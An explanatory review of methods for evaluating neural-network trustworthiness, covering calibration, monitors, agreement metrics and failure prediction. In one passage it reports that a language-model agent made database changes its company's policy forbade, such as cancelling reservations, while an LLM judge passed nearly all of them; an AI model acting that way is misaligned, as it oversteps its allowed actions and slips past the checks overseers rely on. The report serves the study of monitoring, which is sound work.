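# Evaluating the trustworthiness of deep neural networks: what existing approaches measure and whether they agree

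## What is being judged, and what agreement between evaluations means

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure sets using examples. Engineers use such networks to read medical scans, steer cars and screen bank customers. Nobody wrote the rules that a network follows, so nobody can check it by reading them, and researchers have developed many other ways to find out whether people can rely on it. Some methods compare a network's stated confidence with how often it is right. Others look for inputs unlike its training data, attack it, prove things about it, or inspect its inner workings. Each method produces a number or a verdict, but the methods do not all judge the same object, and "agreement" between them can mean at least four different things.

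### Classifiers, data and the missing label

Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, which are networks that sort each input into one of a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, is a typical case. A photograph enters the network as 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each) and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers that reach it, applies a simple non-linear function, and outputs new numbers, the activations, to the next layer. The last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to one:

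p(class i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the largest number, and its confidence is that number, 0.67. Softmax would produce three such numbers from any logits, including those for a photograph that belongs to none of the classes. So although 0.67 has the form of a probability, we have to test whether it behaves like one.

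Developers divide their labelled examples into training data, used to set the weights; validation data, used to choose settings; and test data, held back to measure the result. Deployment data are the inputs the network receives in use. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) compares monitors using CIFAR-10, divided into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The CIFAR-10 network, with about 2.9 million weights, classified 8,045 of the test images correctly and 1,955 wrongly.

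Anyone can count those 1,955 errors because every test image has a label. Inputs in deployment have no labels, which is why the network is needed. Sometimes people learn the correct answer later, when a borrower defaults or a biopsy result comes back, but that may be too late to help. In some cases they never learn it. A bank, for example, does not find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

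Software testers call this the oracle problem, an oracle being whatever decides if a run of a program was correct. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested a substitute for the oracle on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which a language model could change an airline's or a shop's database. A benchmark scores such a conversation by comparing the final database with a correct one. Operators of a live service have no correct database to compare with, so they use a second language model, the judge, to read the transcript and return pass or fail. When run twice, the judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of the conversations. It matched the benchmark's scoring on 56.2%, where two evaluators tossing fair coins would match on 50%. In measurement theory's terms, the judge was reliable, meaning consistent with itself, but not a valid substitute for the benchmark's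 scoring.

The usual alternative is to measure on test data and assume that the result carries over. A good test score is not evidence that the assumptions behind this step hold. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) lists them: the labels are correct, the sample is representative, the world has not changed much since the data was collected, and the metric represents what the user cares about.

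### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Evaluating networks requires distinguishing trust, trustworthiness and reliance, which everyday speech mixes up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, trust is an attitude that one party takes towards another, while trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. People rely on something when they plan around it happening. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus some further ingredient, but they disagree about what that ingredient is. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how people react to failure. Someone who trusted a friend can feel betrayed, whereas someone who relied on an alarm clock that broke can only be disappointed. She held that the further ingredient is goodwill, so trusting people means counting on them to care, not just on their regular habits.

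If that is right, it seems nobody can properly trust a network. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) draws this conclusion for accounts of trust that require the trusted party to have the right kind of motive. According to *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025), some philosophers call trust in artefacts a category mistake. On risk-assessment views, by contrast, to trust someone is just to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, so a network could qualify as easily as a person. Critics reply that these views erase the difference between trust and reliance, which they were supposed to explain.

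The dispute matters less for measurement, because trustworthiness can be defined without reference to motives. Jacovi and colleagues call a network trustworthy *to a contract* if it is capable of keeping that contract, where a contract is any stated behaviour, such as answering correctly, treating two groups alike or withstanding small changes to the input. Whether a network is trustworthy therefore depends on which contract is meant. This seems the most useful definition available, because each evaluation method can be read as a test of some contract, and two methods that disagree are often testing different contracts.

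The definition also shows how trust and trustworthiness can differ. Suppose a user trusts a network because its interface looks polished. Polish and quality may go together, since rich projects can afford both, but the user's trust would survive if somebody quietly made the network worse. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted. They propose testing for it by measuring people's trust, changing the network's real capability, and measuring their trust again. Only the part of their trust that changes is warranted. Reliance can differ from both trust and trustworthiness because it is behaviour. A clinician with only one tool available may act on its output while doubting it, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives this as a reason to measure reliance separately from trust.

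Standards bodies use "trustworthiness" even more broadly. *Update Opacity* (2026) cites an ISO definition of it as the ability "to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", which includes accountability, privacy and controllability. Reliability is one component, roughly the ability to perform as required for a stated time under stated conditions. Most methods for testing networks concern reliability, so a network could pass all of those tests and still leak personal data.

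### One answer, one network, one system

An evaluator can judge a single answer, a whole network, or the system in which the network is installed. Jacovi and colleagues give an example that shows the difference between judging an answer and judging a network. A hypothetical credit-scoring network makes a two-way choice and is right half the time, no better than chance, but it does well on one part of the population and badly on the rest. The network fails any accuracy test, yet a user who knows this pattern can tell which of its answers to use.

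Some scores apply both to single answers and to the whole network. *How Much Can We Really Trust You?* (Wong, Wang and Hryniowski, 2020) gives each answer a score equal to the network's confidence if the answer is right, and one minus the confidence if it is wrong. Averages of these scores give a score for the whole network, called the NetTrustScore. The calculation needs the correct answer, so it works on test data but cannot warn a user about a new case. A monitor, by contrast, judges each answer as the network produces it, without needing the correct one.

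A deployed system includes the network, the threshold below which it abstains, any monitor beside it, the people who read the output, and the inputs from a particular hospital or bank. The same weights used in two hospitals therefore belong to two different systems, and one may deserve reliance even if the other does not. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats this dependence on context as part of what trustworthiness is. Im shows what judging the wrong object can miss. In 11 conversations, the language model made a database change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation. The conversations could still read smoothly, and the judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it was given to read. A crude rule caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change and whether one occurred. However, the rule relies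 on the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was called for, so a live service could not simply adopt it.

### Four kinds of agreement

Two evaluations agree in *value* when they estimate the same property, such as the error rate on next month's inputs, and give the same figure. They agree in *ranking* when networks that do well on one property also do well on another. Ranking is the natural comparison for quantities in different units, such as accuracy and robustness radius. Two detectors agree in their *flags* when they raise alarms on the same inputs. Two evaluations agree in their *verdicts* when they pass and fail the same networks.

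These four are separate facts, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others, as a constructed example shows. Monitors P and Q each score 1,000 answers from network A and 1,000 from network B, giving every answer a probability that it is wrong. The average of those probabilities for a network is the monitor's estimate of that network's error rate. A monitor flags any answer whose probability of being wrong is above 20%, and it passes a network whose estimated error rate is below 5%.

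| What P and Q agree on | P's estimates for A and B | Q's estimates for A and B | Flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values only (nearly) | 4.9%, 5.1% | 5.1%, 4.9% | none in common |
| Ranking only | 1%, 2% | 10%, 20% | none in common |
| Flags only | 9%, 3% | 3%, 9% | the same 100 per network |
| Verdicts only | 1%, 4% | 4%, 1% | none in common |

In the top row, the estimates differ by only a fifth of a percentage point, but the monitors rank the networks in opposite orders and pass different ones. In the flags row, both monitors pick out the same 100 answers from each network, but P gives A's flagged answers a 90% chance of being wrong and B's a 30% chance, while Q does the reverse. The agreement in the last row is the least reassuring, because a lenient pass mark can make almost any two evaluations agree. Real results are rarely this extreme, but a paper that reports one kind of agreement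 still has to show any other kind separately.

### Scoring alarms and comparing rankings

To score a monitor on labelled data, one sorts its decisions into a table of four counts, the confusion matrix. The convention here is that "positive" means *the network is wrong*:

- a true positive (TP) is an alarm on a wrong answer;
- a false positive (FP) is an alarm on a correct answer, a false alarm;
- a false negative (FN) is a wrong answer that passes without an alarm;
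- a true negative (TN) is a correct answer left alone.

Authors do not all use "positive" to mean the same thing. Pinconschi and colleagues note that it traditionally means a correct prediction, but that a monitor called SelfChecker uses it for a wrong one. The published tables for a second tool, DeepInfer, seem to swap the two categories. For one diabetes network, the 119 correct answers appear under a heading defined as covering wrong ones.

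SelfChecker compares a network's final answer with the classes that its inner layers indicate, and raises an alarm when most of the selected layers indicate a different class. When Pinconschi and colleagues ran it on their CIFAR-10 network, it caught 1,251 of the 1,955 errors (64%) and raised false alarms on 239 of the 8,045 correct answers (3%). Its decisions were right 90.6% of the time, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right 80.5% of the time on the same network.

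The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this flattery by using all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It runs from −1, where every decision is wrong, through 0 for chance, to 1. For SelfChecker the numerator is 9,597,050 and the denominator is about 14,122,000, which gives 0.68. For a monitor that never raises an alarm, the fraction is 0/0, and the score is 0 by convention.

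The MCC also stays the same when "positive" and "negative" swap meanings, but the popular F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), can change. On SelfChecker's counts, F1 is 73% when "positive" means wrong and 94% when it means correct, so two papers could report very different F1 scores for identical behaviour.

The MCC also has a weakness for comparisons across networks, because it depends on how often the network errs. If a monitor with SelfChecker's rates (64% of errors caught and 3% false alarms) is moved from a network that is wrong on 20% of its inputs to one that is wrong on 2%, its MCC drops to about 0.43. The monitor still tells right from wrong equally well, but most of its alarms are now false.

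The same formula can compare two monitors if the second monitor's alarms replace the ground truth. Equal scores against the ground truth are weak evidence that two monitors flag the same inputs. Suppose two monitors each catch 1,000 of the 1,955 CIFAR-10 errors and never raise a false alarm. Each has an MCC of 0.68 against the ground truth, but they might share as few as 45 catches, in which case the MCC between them is −0.06.

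For rankings the standard tool is Spearman's coefficient. One ranks n networks by each measure, takes the difference d between the two ranks of every network, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Suppose one measure ranks five networks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The differences are −1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, their squares add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. (The short formula assumes no ties. With ties, one gives tied networks their average rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks.)

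With five networks, a coefficient of 0.8 or higher would occur by chance about once in fifteen tries, because 8 of the 120 possible orders match a given order at least that well. The coefficient also ignores how far apart the networks' scores are, so swapping two adjacent networks lowers it by the same amount whether their scores are nearly equal or very different.

Published figures can give a much lower ρ. Wong and colleagues tested four image networks on 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. The most accurate, ResNet-50, was right on 75.6% of them, but it also had the highest average confidence in its wrong answers, 0.565. Among the other three, the more accurate networks were less confident in their wrong answers. If low confidence in wrong answers counts as good, the two rankings have a ρ of −0.2. Four networks are too few to support a general conclusion, but they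 show that the most accurate network in a group can also be the most confident when it is wrong.

### When disagreement is an error

If two methods estimate the same property of the same network on the same inputs and their results differ, at least one is wrong, just as two thermometers in one bath cannot both be right if they read 37 and 41 degrees. If the methods measure different properties, both can be right, and their agreement or disagreement may be a finding about the network.

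Social scientists test measuring instruments by checking that measures of the same concept correlate strongly (convergent validity) and that measures of different concepts correlate less (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this test to language models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks whose rankings they could not use, and compared the rankings from the rest using Spearman's coefficient. Some disagreements were informative, such as the finding that models that scored well at refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests that penalize refusing harmless ones. A single combined "safety" score would have hidden this.

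It is hard to tell whether two methods measure the same property, even when the property has the same name in both. Benchmarks meant to measure bias often ranked the models quite differently. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly constructed, because "bias" may cover several things that need not occur together. The accuracy score on the BBQ benchmark, a widely used test of bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. BBQ's questions describe ambiguous situations, and a model can get them wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning.

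Agreement between methods can be misleading because it may come from a component or input they share. Desai and colleagues tested what made pairs of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks rank models alike. Whether both benchmarks used a language model as judge was a strong predictor, and after controlling for that, measuring the same concept had no predictive value. The same problem can affect monitors. Two monitors that both read the softmax output have little information for detecting an error when a network is confidently wrong. If neither raises an alarm, that is much weaker evidence that the network is right than if two monitors using different signals had raised no alarm.

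Disagreement between evaluators can be useful even when it means one of them is wrong. The two hypothetical monitors that had only 45 catches in common had the same target, so one of them was mistaken wherever they disagreed, and each missed 955 wrong answers. But an operator who ran both and stopped whenever either raised an alarm would have caught all 1,955 wrong answers.

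## Calibration: does stated confidence match accuracy?

A classifier gives a confidence with every answer, so an easy way to evaluate it is to compare its confidence with how often it is right. If a network gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. A network is calibrated if this holds at every level of confidence. It is overconfident if its answers are right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident if they are right more often.

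### The top answer, every class, every group

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the condition for the top answer like this:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

This leaves out the probabilities of all the other classes, which a physician may need in order to rule out the second most likely disease. Class-wise calibration covers them by requiring that, for each class, a fraction p of the inputs given a probability of p for that class belong to it. Suppose a network answers "cat" 500 times and "dog" 500 times, always with a confidence of 0.6, and is right on 80% of the "cat" answers and 40% of the "dog" answers. Its overall accuracy of 60% matches its confidence, but it is not calibrated for either class. An even stricter condition applies to all the probabilities together. For example, among all inputs given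 probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for three classes, the classes must occur with exactly those frequencies.

Errors can also cancel between groups of people. At a confidence of 0.8, a network that reads scans might be right for 90% of younger patients and 70% of older ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 80%, so it passes a calibration test at that confidence. Multicalibration requires calibration within each of many groups, and *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the stronger requirements. To test it, an evaluator has to choose the groups and find enough labelled cases in each.

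### Expected calibration error

Confidence varies continuously, so a test set may contain only one answer with a confidence of exactly 0.8137, and nobody can estimate an accuracy from one answer. The usual way round this is to sort the n test answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers |B_m| in each bin:

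ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Here is a constructed example with 1,000 answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, all answers in a row have the same confidence.

| Bin | Answers | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
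| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.95 | 360 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.020 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.08. Now sort the same answers into different bins:

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| ten, each 0.1 wide | 0.08 |
| five, each 0.2 wide | 0.06 |
| five, each holding 200 answers | 0.05 |
| two, each 0.5 wide | 0.03 |

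The third row assumes that the 400 most confident answers split into two halves with 180 correct answers each. The network is the same in every row, but wide bins give lower values because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. In the third row, the answers at 0.55 and 0.65 share a bin whose accuracy and average confidence are both 0.60, so two gaps of 0.15 disappear. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example in which 450 answers with a confidence of 0.52 are all wrong and 550 with a confidence of 0.58 are all right. The ECE with ten bins is 0.003, which looks almost perfect.

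Narrow bins cause the opposite error. They push the estimate of miscalibration up, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy when a bin holds few answers. For a perfectly calibrated network, the average gap in a bin of ten answers at a confidence of 0.8 is about 0.10, compared with 0.01 in a bin of 1,000. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) points out that this upward error also depends on accuracy. It is largest for networks that are right about half the time, so it can distort comparisons between networks that differ in accuracy.

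### Maximum error, adaptive error and the Brier score

An average can hide a large gap in one bin. Maximum calibration error reports only the largest gap, which is 0.15 in the first table. This suits high-risk uses in principle, but the largest gap often comes from a bin with few answers, where noise is greatest. *h-calibration* (2025) leaves the measure out of its comparisons for this reason.

Nixon and colleagues introduced adaptive calibration error, which, unlike ECE, puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and averages the calibration gaps over every class, not just the top one. With a thousand classes, most of the predicted probabilities are close to zero and can dominate the average, so another version ignores probabilities below a threshold. Metric names in this area are unreliable. For example, Nixon and colleagues also define a "static" error, with equal-width bins for each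 class, but *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) reports that the widely used code computes a different quantity under that name.

The Brier score doesn't use bins. In its simplest form, it counts each top answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome. (The full version adds up the squared differences for all classes.) The answers in the table score 0.1595, where lower is better. Only 0.008 of that comes from the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The other 0.1515 arises because answers with the same confidence are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

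A second network also gets 790 of the 1,000 answers right but assigns a confidence of 0.79 to every answer. Its ECE is zero, so it ranks above the first network on ECE. But its Brier score of 0.1659 is worse than that of the first network, whose confidence at least varies with its accuracy. The rankings can differ without either score being wrong, because the Brier score combines calibration with how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

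### Temperature scaling

Miscalibration is often easy to reduce without retraining. The standard method, temperature scaling, works as follows:

1. Freeze the weights and run the network on labelled examples that it did not see in training.
2. Record the logits for each example.
3. Find the one positive number T, the temperature, that minimises the average of −log(probability of the correct class) when every logit is divided by T before softmax.
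4. Use the same T for every new input.

The new probabilities are

p(class i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67 at T = 1, 0.51 at T = 2, and 0.87 at T = 0.5. A confident wrong answer adds a lot to the quantity in step 3, so an overconfident network gets a T above 1. Guo and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-110, a 110-layer image network, on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. The method reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

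Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number. This preserves the order of the logits, and softmax preserves it too, so the chosen answer cannot change and accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proved that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. More flexible adjustments can also overfit. Matrix scaling, which fits a full matrix of weights to the logits, raised the ECE of the same ResNet-110 to 25.49%.

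The guarantee holds only within each input, so changing T can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. At T = 1, logits of 10, 9.9 and 0 give a confidence of 0.52, and logits of 1, 0 and 0 give 0.58. At T = 2, the first input's confidence is 0.51 and the second's is 0.45. This matters to anyone who uses confidence to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

A single temperature can correct only a general tendency towards too much or too little confidence. It can't fix the network in the table, which is underconfident at 0.55 and overconfident at 0.65, or the one that is right on 80% of its "cat" answers and 40% of its "dog" answers. The method also fails if the network makes no mistakes on the examples used to find T. Mattei and Loureiro show that the best T is then zero, which gives the network total confidence in every answer. If the set was just too small to contain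 an error, this makes overconfidence worse. They suggest forbidding any T below 1.

### Do the measures rank networks alike?

Two large comparisons seem to contradict each other. Nixon and colleagues recalibrated one network trained on CIFAR-10 with eight methods and ranked the results by 32 measures. Six of the eight methods came first under at least one measure. Changing only the bins in ECE, from equal widths to equal numbers of predictions, moved temperature scaling from first to fifth.

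*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 117,702 image networks and found much more agreement between measures. It measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs of networks that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. ECE ranked the networks much as most other measures did, including the Brier score. The class-wise errors agreed less, and the one with equal-size bins correlated negatively with other widely accepted measures on a reduced version of ImageNet.

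The two results are compatible because the studies ranked different things. Networks that haven't been recalibrated can differ widely in how overconfident they are, and almost any measure will detect that. Recalibration removes most of the difference, and what remains is small enough for noise and the choice of bins to determine the order. Tao and colleagues' data support this explanation. After temperature scaling, the ranking by ECE with 100 bins had almost nothing in common with the ranking with 500 bins. The rankings before and after scaling were also nearly uncorrelated, so which network is better calibrated depends on whether the user intends to recalibrate.

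Tao and colleagues conclude from the negative correlation that the class-wise error with equal-size bins may be unreliable. Disagreement alone doesn't show this, because the class-wise error covers every class, while ECE covers only the top answer. Nixon and colleagues recommend both class-wise measurement and equal-size bins. We would need to know the true calibration error to decide between the two measures.

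Berta and colleagues constructed test data for which the true calibration error can be computed exactly. They took 344 classifiers of tabular data from *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, and fitted a separate model that converts each classifier's output into a probability for each class. They replaced the real test labels with random ones drawn from those probabilities. On two-class tasks, most estimators that, like ECE, are fitted to the same points they are scored on overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials.

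Their alternative, V-ECE, fits a recalibration on four fifths of the data and measures how much it improves the probabilities on the remaining fifth. A poor fit can only reduce the measured improvement, so on average the estimate never exceeds the true calibration error, but it is often too low. On tasks with more than two classes, the typical estimate was 71 or 72% of the true error when the error was an ordinary distance, and 30% when it was squared. Despite these underestimates, V-ECE ranked classifiers better than the other estimators did on those tasks. On two-class tasks, the estimators that overestimate the error gave better rankings when the error was not squared.

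A deeper problem with binned errors is that they can favour a useless forecast over a perfect one. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Imagine 10,000 days on which the true chance of rain is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One forecaster always gives the true chance, and another always says 50%. The second forecaster's days all fall into one large bin, where chance gaps between the forecast and the frequency of rain nearly vanish. The first forecaster's days are spread over, say, 100 bins, and the expected error is about ten times as large. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), every calibration measure known until then gave forecasters some such reason to misreport when the sample was finite.

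Lu and colleagues compared versions of one small image network on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling. The relationship between ECE and predictive quality reversed when they went from 5 bins to 2,000, while a squared, class-wise error of their own design kept nearly the same ranking. But like the Brier score, their error measures something besides calibration, because it is designed never to give the more informative of two calibrated networks a worse expected score.

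Networks that predict quantities instead of classes raise similar difficulties. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) tested calibration measures for these networks on 16 datasets. On one dataset, the same model scored as highly reliable on one group of measures and got the lowest rating on another.

### Are more accurate networks better or worse calibrated?

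Guo and colleagues popularized the study of calibration in 2017 by reporting that networks had become less calibrated as they became more accurate. They tested the leading image networks of the time (ResNets, Wide ResNets and DenseNets) and a few text networks. All the image networks were convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the picture. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 was more accurate than LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

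The proposed explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by moving the probabilities closer to 1, which makes the network more confident. In one run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared the calibration of 180 image networks from 16 families, including AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. They found that several of the newest and most accurate families were also among the best calibrated. Vision Transformers, which use an architecture first designed for language, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither that architecture nor convolutions, did best. BiT, a family of large ResNets pretrained on very large labelled collections, also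 did well.

This reverses the trend between generations of networks but does not refute what Guo and colleagues saw, because within most families the larger and more accurate members still had slightly higher calibration error on ordinary test images. Minderer and colleagues could also make the link between accuracy and ECE positive or negative for BiT networks after temperature scaling, just by changing the number of bins.

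*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the trend had since reversed again. It compared three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with older ones, and the more accurate networks were underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of ImageNet images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, making ConvNeXt the better calibrated of the two.

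In other studies, the relationship between accuracy and calibration varies. Tao and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, more accurate networks were better calibrated only among those with accuracy above 90%. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 networks in *Beyond Accuracy* and found that larger training sets improved both accuracy and calibration. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* reports a rank correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and ECE for a group of recent vision-language models, so ECE adds little information beyond accuracy for those models.

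In *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), less accurate models tended to have larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent link between size and calibration in three families of language and image models. Accuracy is therefore a poor proxy for calibration, since whether more accurate models are better or worse calibrated depends on their design, their training and whether anyone has recalibrated them.

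When accuracy and calibration conflict, accuracy may matter more. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT networks, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. They assigned a fixed penalty to each withheld answer and a higher penalty to each wrong one. The more accurate network had the lower overall penalty as long as the user withheld no more than about 70% of the answers.

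### What a calibration result assumes

Every calibration figure depends on labelled data that resemble the data in use. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Hekler and colleagues tested recalibration when this assumption fails, using ImageNet pictures with added blur, noise and other corruptions. At the highest severity, EVA's ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without recalibration. EVA started out underconfident, and the corruptions lowered its accuracy more than its confidence, which partly offset the underconfidence. Temperature scaling, fitted to clean images, had already removed the underconfidence that would have offset the larger fall in accuracy.

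Results may not carry over between tasks either. In Tao and colleagues' data, a design's calibration on CIFAR-10 did not correlate positively with its calibration on the reduced ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on all four medical image collections they tested, whatever the design's generation.

Even when the data match, calibration describes an average over many cases. A single scan cannot show whether 0.8 was the right confidence, because the answer is either right or wrong. The confidence can also differ from the accuracy for a particular group of patients. In the hospital example, the model's answers have a 70% chance of being right for older patients and a 90% chance for younger ones, but both groups receive the same calibrated confidence of 0.8.

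## Failure prediction: can wrong answers be told from right ones?

Failure prediction aims to identify which of a network's answers are wrong before someone acts on them. It gives each answer a score, so that right answers tend to score high and wrong ones low. The score can be the network's own confidence or anything else computable from the input and the network. Its main use is abstention, in which the system withholds answers that score below a threshold and passes those cases to a person or a fallback routine.

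Coverage is the share of inputs that still get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among the answers given. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes a ResNet-18 that gets about 5% of CIFAR-10 images wrong if it answers all of them. When it withholds the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence, about 0.5% of the rest are wrong.

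### AUROC, AURC and AUGRC

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every right answer scores above every wrong one. Only the order of the scores matters, so scores of 0.6 and 0.5 separate a right answer from a wrong one as well as 0.99 and 0.01 do.

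The AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve) evaluates abstention directly. Varying the threshold traces a curve of selective risk against coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area under this curve as the average selective risk over evenly spaced coverages, so lower is better. A monitor such as SelfChecker, which outputs only yes or no, gives a single point on the curve.

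Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a variant called the AUGRC, which averages a "generalized" risk instead:

selective risk = wrong answers given / all answers given

generalized risk = wrong answers given / all inputs received

For a network with accuracy a, the new measure works out as

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

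This is half the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, either both are wrong or only the higher-scoring one is wrong.

Two hypothetical networks are each right 80% of the time. Network A assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every answer. Network B assigns 0.6 to its right answers and 0.5 to its wrong ones.

| Measure | Better is | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | lower | 0 | 0.42 |
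| Brier score (top answer) | lower | 0.160 | 0.178 |
| AUROC | higher | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC | lower | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| AUGRC | lower | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If B's two confidence values fall in separate bins, the right answers contribute 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to its ECE and the wrong ones contribute 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, for a total of 0.42. B is therefore badly calibrated but finds every error, whereas A is useless for finding errors even though its calibration is perfect.

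B's fault is less serious than A's because it is easy to repair. A few labelled examples would show that B is always right when its confidence is 0.6 and always wrong when it is 0.5, and the user could then replace those numbers with 1 and 0. Nothing computed from A's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence. But separation helps only a user who is free to act on it. As Galil and colleagues point out, a weather forecaster who must give a probability every day cannot abstain, and for that job calibration is the better test.

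### How accuracy leaks into the measures

AUROC does not depend on how many answers are wrong, whereas AURC and AUGRC are designed to take this into account. A network that is right 97% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence has an AUGRC of 0.015. This is better than B's 0.02, even though the first network's confidence does not distinguish any of its errors from its right answers. The order reverses under AURC, where the first network scores 0.03 and B scores 0.02.

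An older correction, E-AURC, subtracts the best AURC that a network of the same accuracy could achieve, but it does not remove the effect of accuracy. Galil and colleagues compare two networks that both give constant confidence, one right 20% of the time and the other 80%. Neither network's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, yet their E-AURCs are 0.32 and 0.18.

AUROC can also mislead when accuracy changes. Suppose a network gives five answers which, from most to least confident, are right, right, right, wrong, right. Three of the four right answers rank above the wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the network then gets the last answer wrong too, the AUROC rises to 1. Galil and colleagues reply that such cases are constructed and unlikely in real networks, whose confidence would change along with their answers. It remains a concern for methods that retrain the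 network, because each retrained network makes its own errors, and some sets of errors are easier to detect than others.

Traub and colleagues make a different criticism of AURC, that it gives too much weight to confident errors. With 1,000 answers, an error in the most confident position adds about eleven times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to the AUGRC. In one case on CIFAR-10, they found that one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking, but the other had the better AURC. This was largely due to the four most confident errors out of 446, which were on ambiguous or mislabeled images. When they ranked 13 scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

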